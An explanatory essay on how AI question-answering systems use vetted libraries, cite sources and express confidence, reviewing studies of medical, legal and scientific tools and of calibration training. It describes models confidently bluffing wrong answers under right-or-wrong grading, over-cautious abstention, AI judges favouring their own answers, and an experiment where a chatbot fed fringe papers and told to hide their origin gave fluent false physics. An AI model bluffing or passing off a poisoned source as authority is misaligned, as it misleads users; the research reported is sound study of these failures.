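Einarsson and colleagues also tested the effect of the list of trusted sites by running the 287 questions again, once with the list in the prompt and once without it. Listed sites received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it, so most citations went elsewhere even with the list. An unlisted site is not necessarily a bad one, so these figures measure compliance with the list, not the trustworthiness of the sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman likewise found that listing trusted sites in the prompt had only a weak effect.

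The experiment also showed that small differences in setup changed which sources the model cited far more than the list did. This may matter more than the first finding to anyone who runs such a service. In the main study, the web version never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in its 287 answers. In the experiment, the same model with nearly the same prompt cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The experiment made the model return its citations in a structured format and ran a few days apart from the main study, and one or both of these differences caused the change. Operators therefore need to audit the sources cited by the system the public will use, because tests on a slightly different version may not apply.

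A hard allowlist would solve the problem of compliance. Einarsson and colleagues did not test one, but their results show a difficulty with approving whole sites. The mainstream news portal Vísir publishes its own journalism and, in a clearly separate section, opinion pieces by members of the public. Every Vísir page that reviewers flagged as untrustworthy was one of these opinion pieces. An allowlist of whole sites would have to either admit them or lose Vísir's news reports too. An allowlist of site sections would work better but take more effort to maintain.

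### How bad does a wrong answer have to be?

The Icelandic figures allow a rough calculation of when the library's caution is worth its lower coverage. Out of 100 questions:

Library: 48.5 × 0.89 ≈ 43.2 right, 48.5 × 0.11 ≈ 5.3 wrong

Web: 91.5 × 0.85 ≈ 77.8 right, 91.5 × 0.15 ≈ 13.7 wrong

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and a question left unanswered counts as 0. The library is better when

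43.2 − 5.3c > 77.8 − 13.7c

which means that c must be greater than 34.6 / 8.4, or about 4.1. In other words, the library comes out ahead only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

This is only an illustration, because the difference between 89% and 85% could be due to chance. If both versions were 87% accurate, the web's additional answers would also be right 87% of the time, and they would be worth having unless c was greater than 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7. A small change in the assumed accuracy therefore greatly changes the break-even value of c.

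Still, the calculation helps explain why the same design can suit one service and not another. A wrong answer about the dose of a heart drug can do far more than seven times as much harm as a right one does good, which usually isn't true of an answer about the date of a parliamentary vote. The calculation also assumes that leaving a question unanswered does no harm, which is doubtful because the user may then ask a less careful chatbot.

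A system could use both by searching the library first, turning to the web when the library has nothing, and telling the user which it used. Einarsson and colleagues suggest something similar for Evrópuvefur, letting the web version cite the service's own articles. They had left these off its list of trusted sites to measure the quality of everything else. A combined system would keep the library's good answers, but its accuracy on the remaining questions would depend on the web search, and the study doesn't report accuracy on those questions separately.

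### Medical guidelines as a library

Mistakes in medicine can be very harmful, and its professional guidelines make a convenient library. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions based on the German guideline for oral cancer. In their first comparison, a version of ChatGPT with access to the guideline scored 3.80 out of 5 for accuracy, while four other models without it scored between 2.54 and 2.86. But only the version with the guideline ran on GPT-5, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap.

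The researchers then ran a much better test. Five models each answered the questions with and without the guideline. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer, without being told which model wrote it or whether that model had used the guideline.

| Model | Accuracy without guideline (1–5) | Accuracy with it | Hallucinated answers without it | Hallucinated answers with it |
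|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on average. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5, the two strongest models, were smaller and not statistically significant, partly because these models had less room to improve. Hallucinations became much rarer in every model. The judge counted an answer as hallucinated if it invented specifics or contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

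The researchers removed citations from the answers to keep their human reviewers blind, but three surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time whether an answer had used the guideline. The AI judge's ratings agreed well with the surgeons', but this is limited reassurance because the judge could have the same bias toward answers that resemble the guideline. The judge did not simply favor longer answers, since those that used the guideline were much shorter.

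A bigger limitation is that the reference answers came from the guideline itself, so the models with access to it could consult the source they were marked against. A model that gave sound advice from another country's guideline could have lost marks. The measured fall in hallucinations also depends on how one counts them. In the first comparison, reviewers found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, whereas the AI judge later found them in 36%. Vollmer and colleagues don't treat these two figures as comparable. Comparing each model's scores with and without the guideline, using the same judge, is more informative than either figure alone.

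Better retrieval could still help. The search found the right part of the guideline for 92% of the questions. DeepSeek scored 4.44 when it relied on the search, and 4.96 with no hallucinations when it was given the correct section directly. None of these models could search the web, so the benchmark compares answers from a library with answers from the models' memory, not with answers from web search.

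The rheumatology chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o, used the method with real patients. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they answered 6,291 questions from people who had mostly heard about them from their doctors or patient groups. An AI judge rated 79.1% of the answers fully correct, 14.9% partly correct and 6.0% incorrect. Two rheumatologists rated a sample of 100 answers, and their correctness ratings agreed substantially with the judge's (0.82 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement).

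The judge was much less reliable at assessing whether the retrieved passages supported an answer, and its agreement with a rheumatologist on this was weak, at 0.38. It rated only 45.0% of the answers fully supported. If the true figure is close to that, many of the correct answers contained something that the passages did not support. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether an ordinary chatbot would have given patients better or worse answers.

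Some of the errors came from the guidelines. One chatbot told a user that no drug in a class called JAK inhibitors was approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of spinal arthritis. This matched the guideline, but regulators had approved such drugs since its publication. Wilhelmi and colleagues had loaded the latest valid German guideline for each disease, so choosing guidelines more carefully would not have prevented the error. The operator would have needed to add a source that is updated more often, such as a register of drug approvals.

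### Tests of commercial tools

OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for doctors, is one of the few such products that researchers have compared with general models that could search the web. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026. 149 American doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them.

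The doctors preferred OpenEvidence on all five criteria. For accuracy, the share of comparisons it won was 24.7 percentage points higher than the share it lost. Against GPT-5.5, for example, doctors rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and the rest were ties. OpenEvidence also led on questions from HealthBench, a separate medical test set, though by only 14.1 points.

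These are preferences, so they don't show how often any of the systems was wrong. The doctors spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, which left little time to check claims against the literature. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was on source quality, at 38.8 points, but in the main analysis the doctors saw the answers without citations. They may have been responding to guidelines mentioned in the text or to a general impression of authority. A smaller group who did see the citations gave similar ratings.

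The test was not fully independent either. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions and ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and about 1% completed the evaluation. Roughly half of the participants already had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, by a smaller margin.

Feng and colleagues discuss an earlier study with the opposite result, in which general models outperformed specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. Twelve doctors at one institution rated the answers in that study. Its questions came from an institutional version of ChatGPT, while Feng's came from OpenEvidence, so in each study the kind of tool that did better was the kind people had originally asked. Both results could be right, since doctors may well ask the two kinds of tool different questions. Neither study isolates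 the effect of vetted sources, because OpenEvidence differs from a general chatbot in much more than its library.

Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The AI judges usually agreed with the doctors about which system was best but ranked the others differently from the doctors, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the AI judges in the guideline studies, although Vollmer and colleagues used a judge from a developer whose models they were not testing.

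In law, published statutes and court decisions are an obvious vetted library. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two large legal publishers, with about 200 questions. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, depending on the product, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal library. Even with a curated database of real cases, the models sometimes misdescribed those cases. The tests took place in 2024, so current versions may do better.

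The makers of Consensus, a search tool for academic papers, guarantee that every paper it cites exists. *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* describes a more informal test, in which a writer at McGill University's Office for Science and Society spent a few days in September 2025 trying to make the tool fail. He found no invented references, although he did not check all of them. When he asked about "venous vitreous adenoma", a disease he had made up, the tool reported that it had found no relevant research.

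The problems lay in how Consensus summarised real papers. It sometimes shows a coloured bar with the share of papers that answer "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no" to a question. For whether ivermectin can treat cancer, the bar pointed towards yes, but the text below it explained that there was not enough evidence in humans. Counting papers gives a study in mice the same weight as a large clinical trial. The wording of a question also affected the answer. A question about the "benefits" of cupping, an alternative therapy, got a favourable reply, but one about the "scientific consensus" got a reply describing weak evidence. Even identical questions about paracetamol in pregnancy got different answers, only one of which mentioned that the illness being treated might explain the apparent risk.

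McGill OSS also points out that any library of academic papers is likely to lack much of the criticism of fringe therapies. Researchers who believe in a therapy publish papers about it, while many of its critics write in magazines and blogs or speak on podcasts. This may be why Consensus, which searches only journals, credited ear acupuncture with some health benefits. Although the open web contains more nonsense about such therapies, it also contains more of the criticism.

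The writer then put four questions to Consensus, OpenEvidence, two other academic tools and four general chatbots. The academic tools were not clearly better, though four questions are far too few to rank the tools. ChatGPT treated homeopathy as an open debate and Copilot more or less endorsed it, but ChatGPT and Gemini both gave the important caveat about paracetamol that OpenEvidence left out.

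### The same method with a bad library

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, deliberately built two bad libraries. Two physicists chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant from viXra, an online archive for physics outside the mainstream. The constant, roughly 1/137, sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure it but have no accepted explanation for its value. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic. The team then uploaded each set to a customised version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1, without retraining the model.

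The physicists asked 11 questions and marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on each, and the customised versions scored between 0 and 2. When asked whether the fine-structure constant can be derived from the most efficient ways of packing objects, ordinary ChatGPT replied that the idea has no theoretical basis. The customised version replied that it can be, and cited calculations with spheres and lattices. The answers were fluent and detailed, and the team members who were not physicists could not have told which were wrong without help.

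The papers were not the only cause, because the team had also told the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. The team did not test the papers without these instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm ten bad papers would do alone. The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and written the questions.

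But an honest operator gives a chatbot much the same instruction when telling it to keep strictly to a clinical guideline. GPT-5.1 could answer the physics questions well without the library, but the set-up stopped it from using what it had learned in training. Going beyond the guidelines was a fault in the rheumatology chatbots, but here it would have protected the user. Someone who knew physics could also have recognised the problem from a list of the uploaded papers, which Collins and colleagues had deliberately hidden.

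## How is a model taught to say how sure it is?

The wording of an answer often doesn't show how likely it is to be wrong, whether it comes from a vetted library or the open web. The physics chatbots that relied on fringe papers wrote as fluently as ordinary ChatGPT. Developers can train a model to say how confident it is in each answer, or to decline to answer when its confidence is low. Either way, they need to score the model's confidence as well as its answers.

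### Scoring confidence

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same check works for a model that gives a confidence with each answer. Suppose it gives ten answers, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
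| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

(5/10 × 0.10) + (5/10 × 0.20) = 0.15

The Brier score scores each answer separately and averages the results. Each answer's score is (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here the average is (0.85 + 1.40) / 10 = 0.225. A lower score is better on both measures.

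Calibration error and the Brier score can give conflicting results. Six of the ten answers were right, so a model that attached 60% to all of them would have a calibration error of zero, even though its confidence would not help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than before, because the Brier score also depends on whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. A low calibration error is by itself only weak evidence that stated confidence is useful.

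### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining always scores 0. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models still state falsehoods confidently after fine-tuning. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained falsehoods.

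The researchers compare the models to students who bluff in exams. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Right-or-wrong grading lowered phi-4's SimpleQA score because Microsoft had taught that model to decline questions when it was unsure of the answer.

Grading can affect a model in two ways. Developers may release whichever version does best on public tests, or they may use right-or-wrong marks as the reward in training. The evidence for the second is better. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning (training in which answers earn rewards). The first is harder to check because companies rarely explain how they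 choose between versions. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which can set its own training rewards whatever the public tests measure.

Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, and let t be the confidence that a designer wants the model to have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering is worthwhile when

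p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. With a penalty of 3, a model with an 80% chance of being right would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should answer. At 70%, it would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain.

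Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose that popular existing tests adopt the penalty, since a few specialised hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others, and that each question include the threshold. If the threshold is hidden, the test-maker's choice of penalty decides whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher. If it is stated, a single model can do well at every threshold by abstaining more as the penalty rises, and testers can check whether it does so without asking it for a probability.

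The thresholds would still be somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which depends on where the model is used, but they consider it impractical to calculate this for every test. They also point out that retrieval doesn't change the incentive, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search of a vetted library returns nothing useful.

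### Training on examples of doubt

One early method trains the model on examples that include a suitable confidence level. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) measured how often GPT-3 got each type of arithmetic problem right, then fine-tuned it to state that rate as its confidence, such as 60% for a type it got right 60% of the time. After training on addition and subtraction, the model's stated confidence was still fairly informative on questions with many correct answers, but on multiplication and division its Brier score was about the same as if it had always stated the same confidence.

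Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) taught refusal in a similar way in *R-Tuning*. They had a model answer the questions in its training set, then added "I am sure" to the examples where its answer matched the key and "I am unsure" to the rest. After they fine-tuned the model on these examples, it became better at answering the questions it knew and declining the others. The researchers reported that this ability carried over to tasks outside the training set.

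The labels in both methods describe the model before fine-tuning. A correct answer reached by luck is labeled "sure". A model that later learns an answer has still been trained to say it is unsure. Sorting questions into only two groups also treats 55% confidence the same as 99%.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning avoids the outdated labels, because it scores the answers that the model is giving at the time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to write out their reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual mark:

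reward = a − (q − a)²

As before, a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.6 of being right. A model that states 0.6 can expect

0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6²) = 0.504 − 0.144 = 0.36

If it claims to be certain, it can expect only

0.6 × (1 − 0) + 0.4 × (0 − 1) = 0.20

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward. The first term grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

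A reward for calibration alone lacks this second property. When Damani and colleagues tried one, the model soon produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero, which was perfectly calibrated because the answers were never right. The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score, another standard rule, gives a penalty of −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If the best available answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that states 30% can expect a total reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero gets 0. In a simple game of predicting the next draw from five options, a model trained with this rule gave an invalid answer almost every time. This did not happen on ordinary questions, where the logarithmic version was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version.

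The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs for two thirds of the 20,000 training questions. The model therefore practised on incomplete evidence, like a system whose library lacks the relevant document. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

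| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: right | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose towards the model's already very high confidence. On the other sets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration became worse. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, RLCR was about one percentage point less accurate on HotpotQA but almost eliminated the calibration error there. It also more than halved the error on the other sets, but 0.21 is still large enough that a user who sees "80%" on an unfamiliar topic can't take it literally.

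The results behind that average vary widely. On TriviaQA, the error fell from 0.38 with the right-or-wrong reward to 0.06 with RLCR. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, where both models were right about 12% of the time, it fell from 0.88 to 0.34. On common-sense questions, it rose from 0.09 to 0.30. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward claimed near-certainty about everything, which happened to be close to its actual accuracy on these questions, since both models got about 91% of them right.

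Prompting a model to express doubt did much less than rewarding it for doing so. When the researchers told the model trained on right-or-wrong marks to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model kept most of its advantage even without writing the analysis, with an error of 0.09.

After training on mathematics, calibration error on other subjects was again lower with RLCR (0.25) than with the right-or-wrong reward (0.49). A version that was first trained on 500 example analyses had the best calibration, but its accuracy outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. This version often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line instruction not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

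The trained models' stated confidence was also inconsistent. If a question has only one right answer, the confidence a model gives to different answers over several attempts should add up to no more than 1. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar topics. All of these models had seven or eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest ones. The newer Qwen3-8B benefited less, both on HotpotQA (0.36 to 0.23) and elsewhere (0.29 to 0.17). *RL-ARC* (2026) applies a similar reward to the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

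### Measuring doubt without asking the model

A developer can also estimate how uncertain a model is by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. A model that has learned the capital of Peru will say Lima all ten times it is asked, though the wording may vary. The same model may invent ten different sums when asked ten times what the harbour master of Whitby earned in 1911.

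Semantic entropy turns this into a number. The system samples several answers to the same question, and a second model groups together the answers that imply each other. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The entropy is 0 when all ten answers mean Lima, and ln 10, or about 2.30, when the answers give ten different salaries. If seven answers agree, two give a second version and one gives a third, the entropy is about 0.80. The answers have to be grouped by meaning because "Lima" and "It's Lima" would otherwise count as disagreement.

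*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones across 30 combinations of models and tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, it averaged 0.79, and a version that treated every wording as a separate answer averaged 0.69. Semantic entropy is useful for detecting wrong answers but far from reliable, and it requires the system to answer each question many times.

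The measure can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. A model trained on the statement that Berlin is the capital of France may answer Berlin ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of 0. Even consistently right answers can change when the prompt does. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (*Illusions of Confidence?*, 2026) took 995 questions that one Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, then added misleading context to the prompt, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

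Xu and colleagues found that related questions help predict which answers a model will keep when challenged. If a model knows who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, for example, it should also be able to answer questions about that person's career. Their score multiplies the share of right answers to the main question by an average of the shares for the related ones. In one test with misleading agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the facts in the top 35% by this score and by 28.8% on those in the bottom 35%. The score needs an answer key, so a developer can use it to audit a model but not to warn a user about a new question. Retrieval often gives a model conflicting documents, so confidence measured without them may be too high.

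### Do the model's words match its doubt?

Users usually see only the wording. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) compared wording with consistency in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* For an answer that makes one claim, their measure is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − consistency|

Decisiveness is how certain the answer sounds, and consistency is how often repeated answers agree with it. Both range from 0 to 1. "It opened in 1911" has a decisiveness of 1. If seven out of ten repeated answers agree, its faithfulness is 0.7. "Probably 1911" would have a higher faithfulness score.

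In tests, models from the Gemini and GPT families answered decisively by default, even when their answers varied each time a question was repeated. When prompted to express uncertainty, they hedged more, but the hedges did not correspond well to the questions they answered inconsistently.

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in judgments about political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They built a scorer for assertive language using 800 human-rated texts, and its scores for GPT-4o's explanations agreed closely with readers' impressions. The explanations' assertiveness was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty, and they overstated that certainty most when it was low.

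Better prompts may reduce the mismatch. In *MetaFaith* (2025), Liu, Yona and colleagues report that carefully designed prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, but that some methods for making confidence match accuracy made the wording less faithful. The two aims differ, since a model that wrongly answers Berlin every time, without hedging, is still perfectly faithful. Users need wording that matches the chance of the answer being right, and faithful wording does this only if the model's internal doubt is well calibrated.

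### How models score when abstaining is an option

AbstentionBench, published by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues in 2025, tests models on questions that they should not answer outright. Its 20 sets of questions include some with no known answer, some that leave out necessary details and some that rest on a false assumption. The researchers tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at it on average, even on mathematics and science, the subjects this training usually covers. A careful instruction helped but did not solve the problem. This fits the case against right-or-wrong rewards, which developers commonly use to train reasoning.

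The test predates the leading models of 2026, but more recent scores are available from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% confident. When the paper came out, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Soon afterwards, Gemini 3 Pro reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

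Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* later listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43 on the same version of the test. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions are almost identical, so memorising the public questions probably explains little of the improvement.

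The company also publishes each model's hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all its answers. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash, which was also among the most accurate models. When the model did not know something, it nearly always answered anyway.

The published figures are enough to estimate how often two of the leading models are right and wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right, the highest share of any model, so its score of 46 means it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply about 58.6% right and 4.6% wrong. The table shows what they would score with different penalties for wrong answers.

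| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Claude would rank first on accuracy, but Gemini would be far ahead under the penalty of 3 that matches a 75% threshold. The last column is a little unfair because a model told about the penalty might abstain more often, which is why Kalai and colleagues state the threshold in the question. Still, it shows how much a designer could miss by choosing a model on accuracy alone.

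Kalai and colleagues called for mainstream tests to penalise guessing, and at least one general ranking of models includes a test that does. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience v1.1 among the nine tests in the company's ranking.

### The cost of too much caution

A model can easily get a low hallucination rate by declining every question. The lowest rate in the earlier table, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B's. This very small model can't have learned most of the answers, so it must have declined nearly all of the questions it didn't know. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three by score, so it scored 46 or less. With so few wrong answers, that means it got no more than about 48% of the questions right.

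For the ten answers at the start of this section, a threshold that kept only the five with a confidence of 90% would raise accuracy from 60% to 80% and lower coverage from 100% to 50%. The user would avoid three wrong answers but lose two right ones. This would help the user if a wrong answer does more than two thirds as much harm as a right one does good. The Icelandic library had a similar effect on coverage without a threshold, because it addressed only about half of the questions.

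Confidence training can also make a model underconfident. RLCR's error of 0.30 on common-sense questions must have been mostly underconfidence, because a model that is right 91% of the time can't be overconfident by much. Someone who asked it an easy question would have seen an unnecessary warning. If warnings appear on answers that are nearly always right, they no longer help users identify the doubtful ones.

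Rewarding refusal also has a drawback during training. Damani and colleagues tried giving half a point for "I don't know" and found that this improved calibration much less than RLCR did. They didn't let that model abstain during testing, which put it at a disadvantage. But they also note that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them, and then it can't learn to solve them.

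An unsure model can also give a less specific answer instead of abstaining. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that isn't sure of a person's birthday might still be able to say "sometime in autumn". If true, a vaguer answer keeps some of the coverage that a refusal would lose. Right-or-wrong grading discourages this too, because naming the season earns no marks when the expected answer is a date.

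### What an answer key can't supply

Any method that trains or tests confidence against right answers depends on someone's answer key. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact match, so a correct answer in different words could be marked wrong. Strictly, the confidence their model learned to state was its chance of matching the key's wording. For mathematics, they kept only problems with numerical answers, because mistakes by the automatic checker could make training unstable. An AI agent wrote the AA-Omniscience questions from authoritative sources, so the score measures agreement with the agent's reading of those sources.

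Random errors in the answer key make a model underconfident. If 5% of the entries are wrong in no particular pattern, a model that always knows the truth scores best by stating 95% confidence. Errors that follow a pattern do more damage because the model can learn them, and even reputable sources can introduce them. An answer key that followed the World Health Organization's public statement of March 2020 would have marked "COVID-19 is airborne" as wrong. Even a good scoring rule would then have rewarded a model for denying it with near-certainty, and the model's calibration would have looked excellent when measured against that key.

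Some questions have no established answer to put in the answer key. Whether magnesium helps people sleep may have a true answer, but nobody can yet grade a model's reply against it. Economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. A developer could ask a panel of them to vote and train the model to predict the result, but a stated 60% would then be a forecast of the vote, not the probability that employment would fall. Whether the law should allow doctors to help terminally ill patients die is a question of values, so even a unanimous panel would not provide a fact that the reward could check.

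## How can a model tell that the evidence is thin or that experts disagree?

A model can be almost certain that a question is unsettled. For example, it might be 95% sure that the research is too thin to show whether magnesium improves sleep. If it gave only the 95% figure, the user could easily think that magnesium is 95% likely to work. If it gave magnesium a 50% chance of working, the user couldn't tell whether good studies had conflicting results or hardly any studies existed.

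Suppose one drug has helped 1 of the 2 patients who tried it and another has helped 500 of 1,000. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every success rate as equally likely at the start, estimates the chance that the next patient will benefit as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where s is the number of patients helped and n the number treated. Both drugs get 0.50. If the next patient does benefit, the estimate for the first drug rises to 3/5 = 0.60, while the second drug's rises to 502/1003, which is still 0.50 to two decimal places. A single probability hides this difference. A candid answer also has to describe how much research there is and, if experts disagree, what they disagree about.

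### Scales for the state of the evidence

Medicine and climate science already have scales for rating how certain a finding is. Many clinical guidelines use GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatments, usually starts at low. Assessors then lower the rating for any of five problems: risk of bias, inconsistent results, evidence about the wrong patients or treatment, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can also raise it, for example when an effect is very large.

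The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates evidence as limited, medium or robust and separately rates agreement as low, medium or high. It combines the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Words such as "likely" belong to a different scale, which expresses numerical probabilities. Limited evidence with high agreement calls for a quite different answer from robust evidence with low agreement.

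| | Low agreement | High agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limited evidence | "There are only a few studies, and they conflict." | "There are only a few studies, but they point the same way." |
| Robust evidence | "There are many studies, and experts interpret them differently." | "This is well established." |

When a model finds a published grade of the evidence, it can include the grade in its answer. But most questions have no grade, and two groups of reviewers can grade the evidence on the same question differently.

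### Does moderate drinking lower mortality?

Two groups of experts reviewed the evidence on alcohol for the same edition of the American dietary guidelines. In December 2024, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, released a review that Congress had requested. The review offered no dietary advice, according to *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* (Lowry, 2024). In January 2025, a federal committee on underage drinking published a draft report by six outside scientists, *Scientific Findings of the Alcohol Intake & Health Study* (Shield, Keyes and colleagues, 2025). Any sensible list of reputable sources would include both reports.

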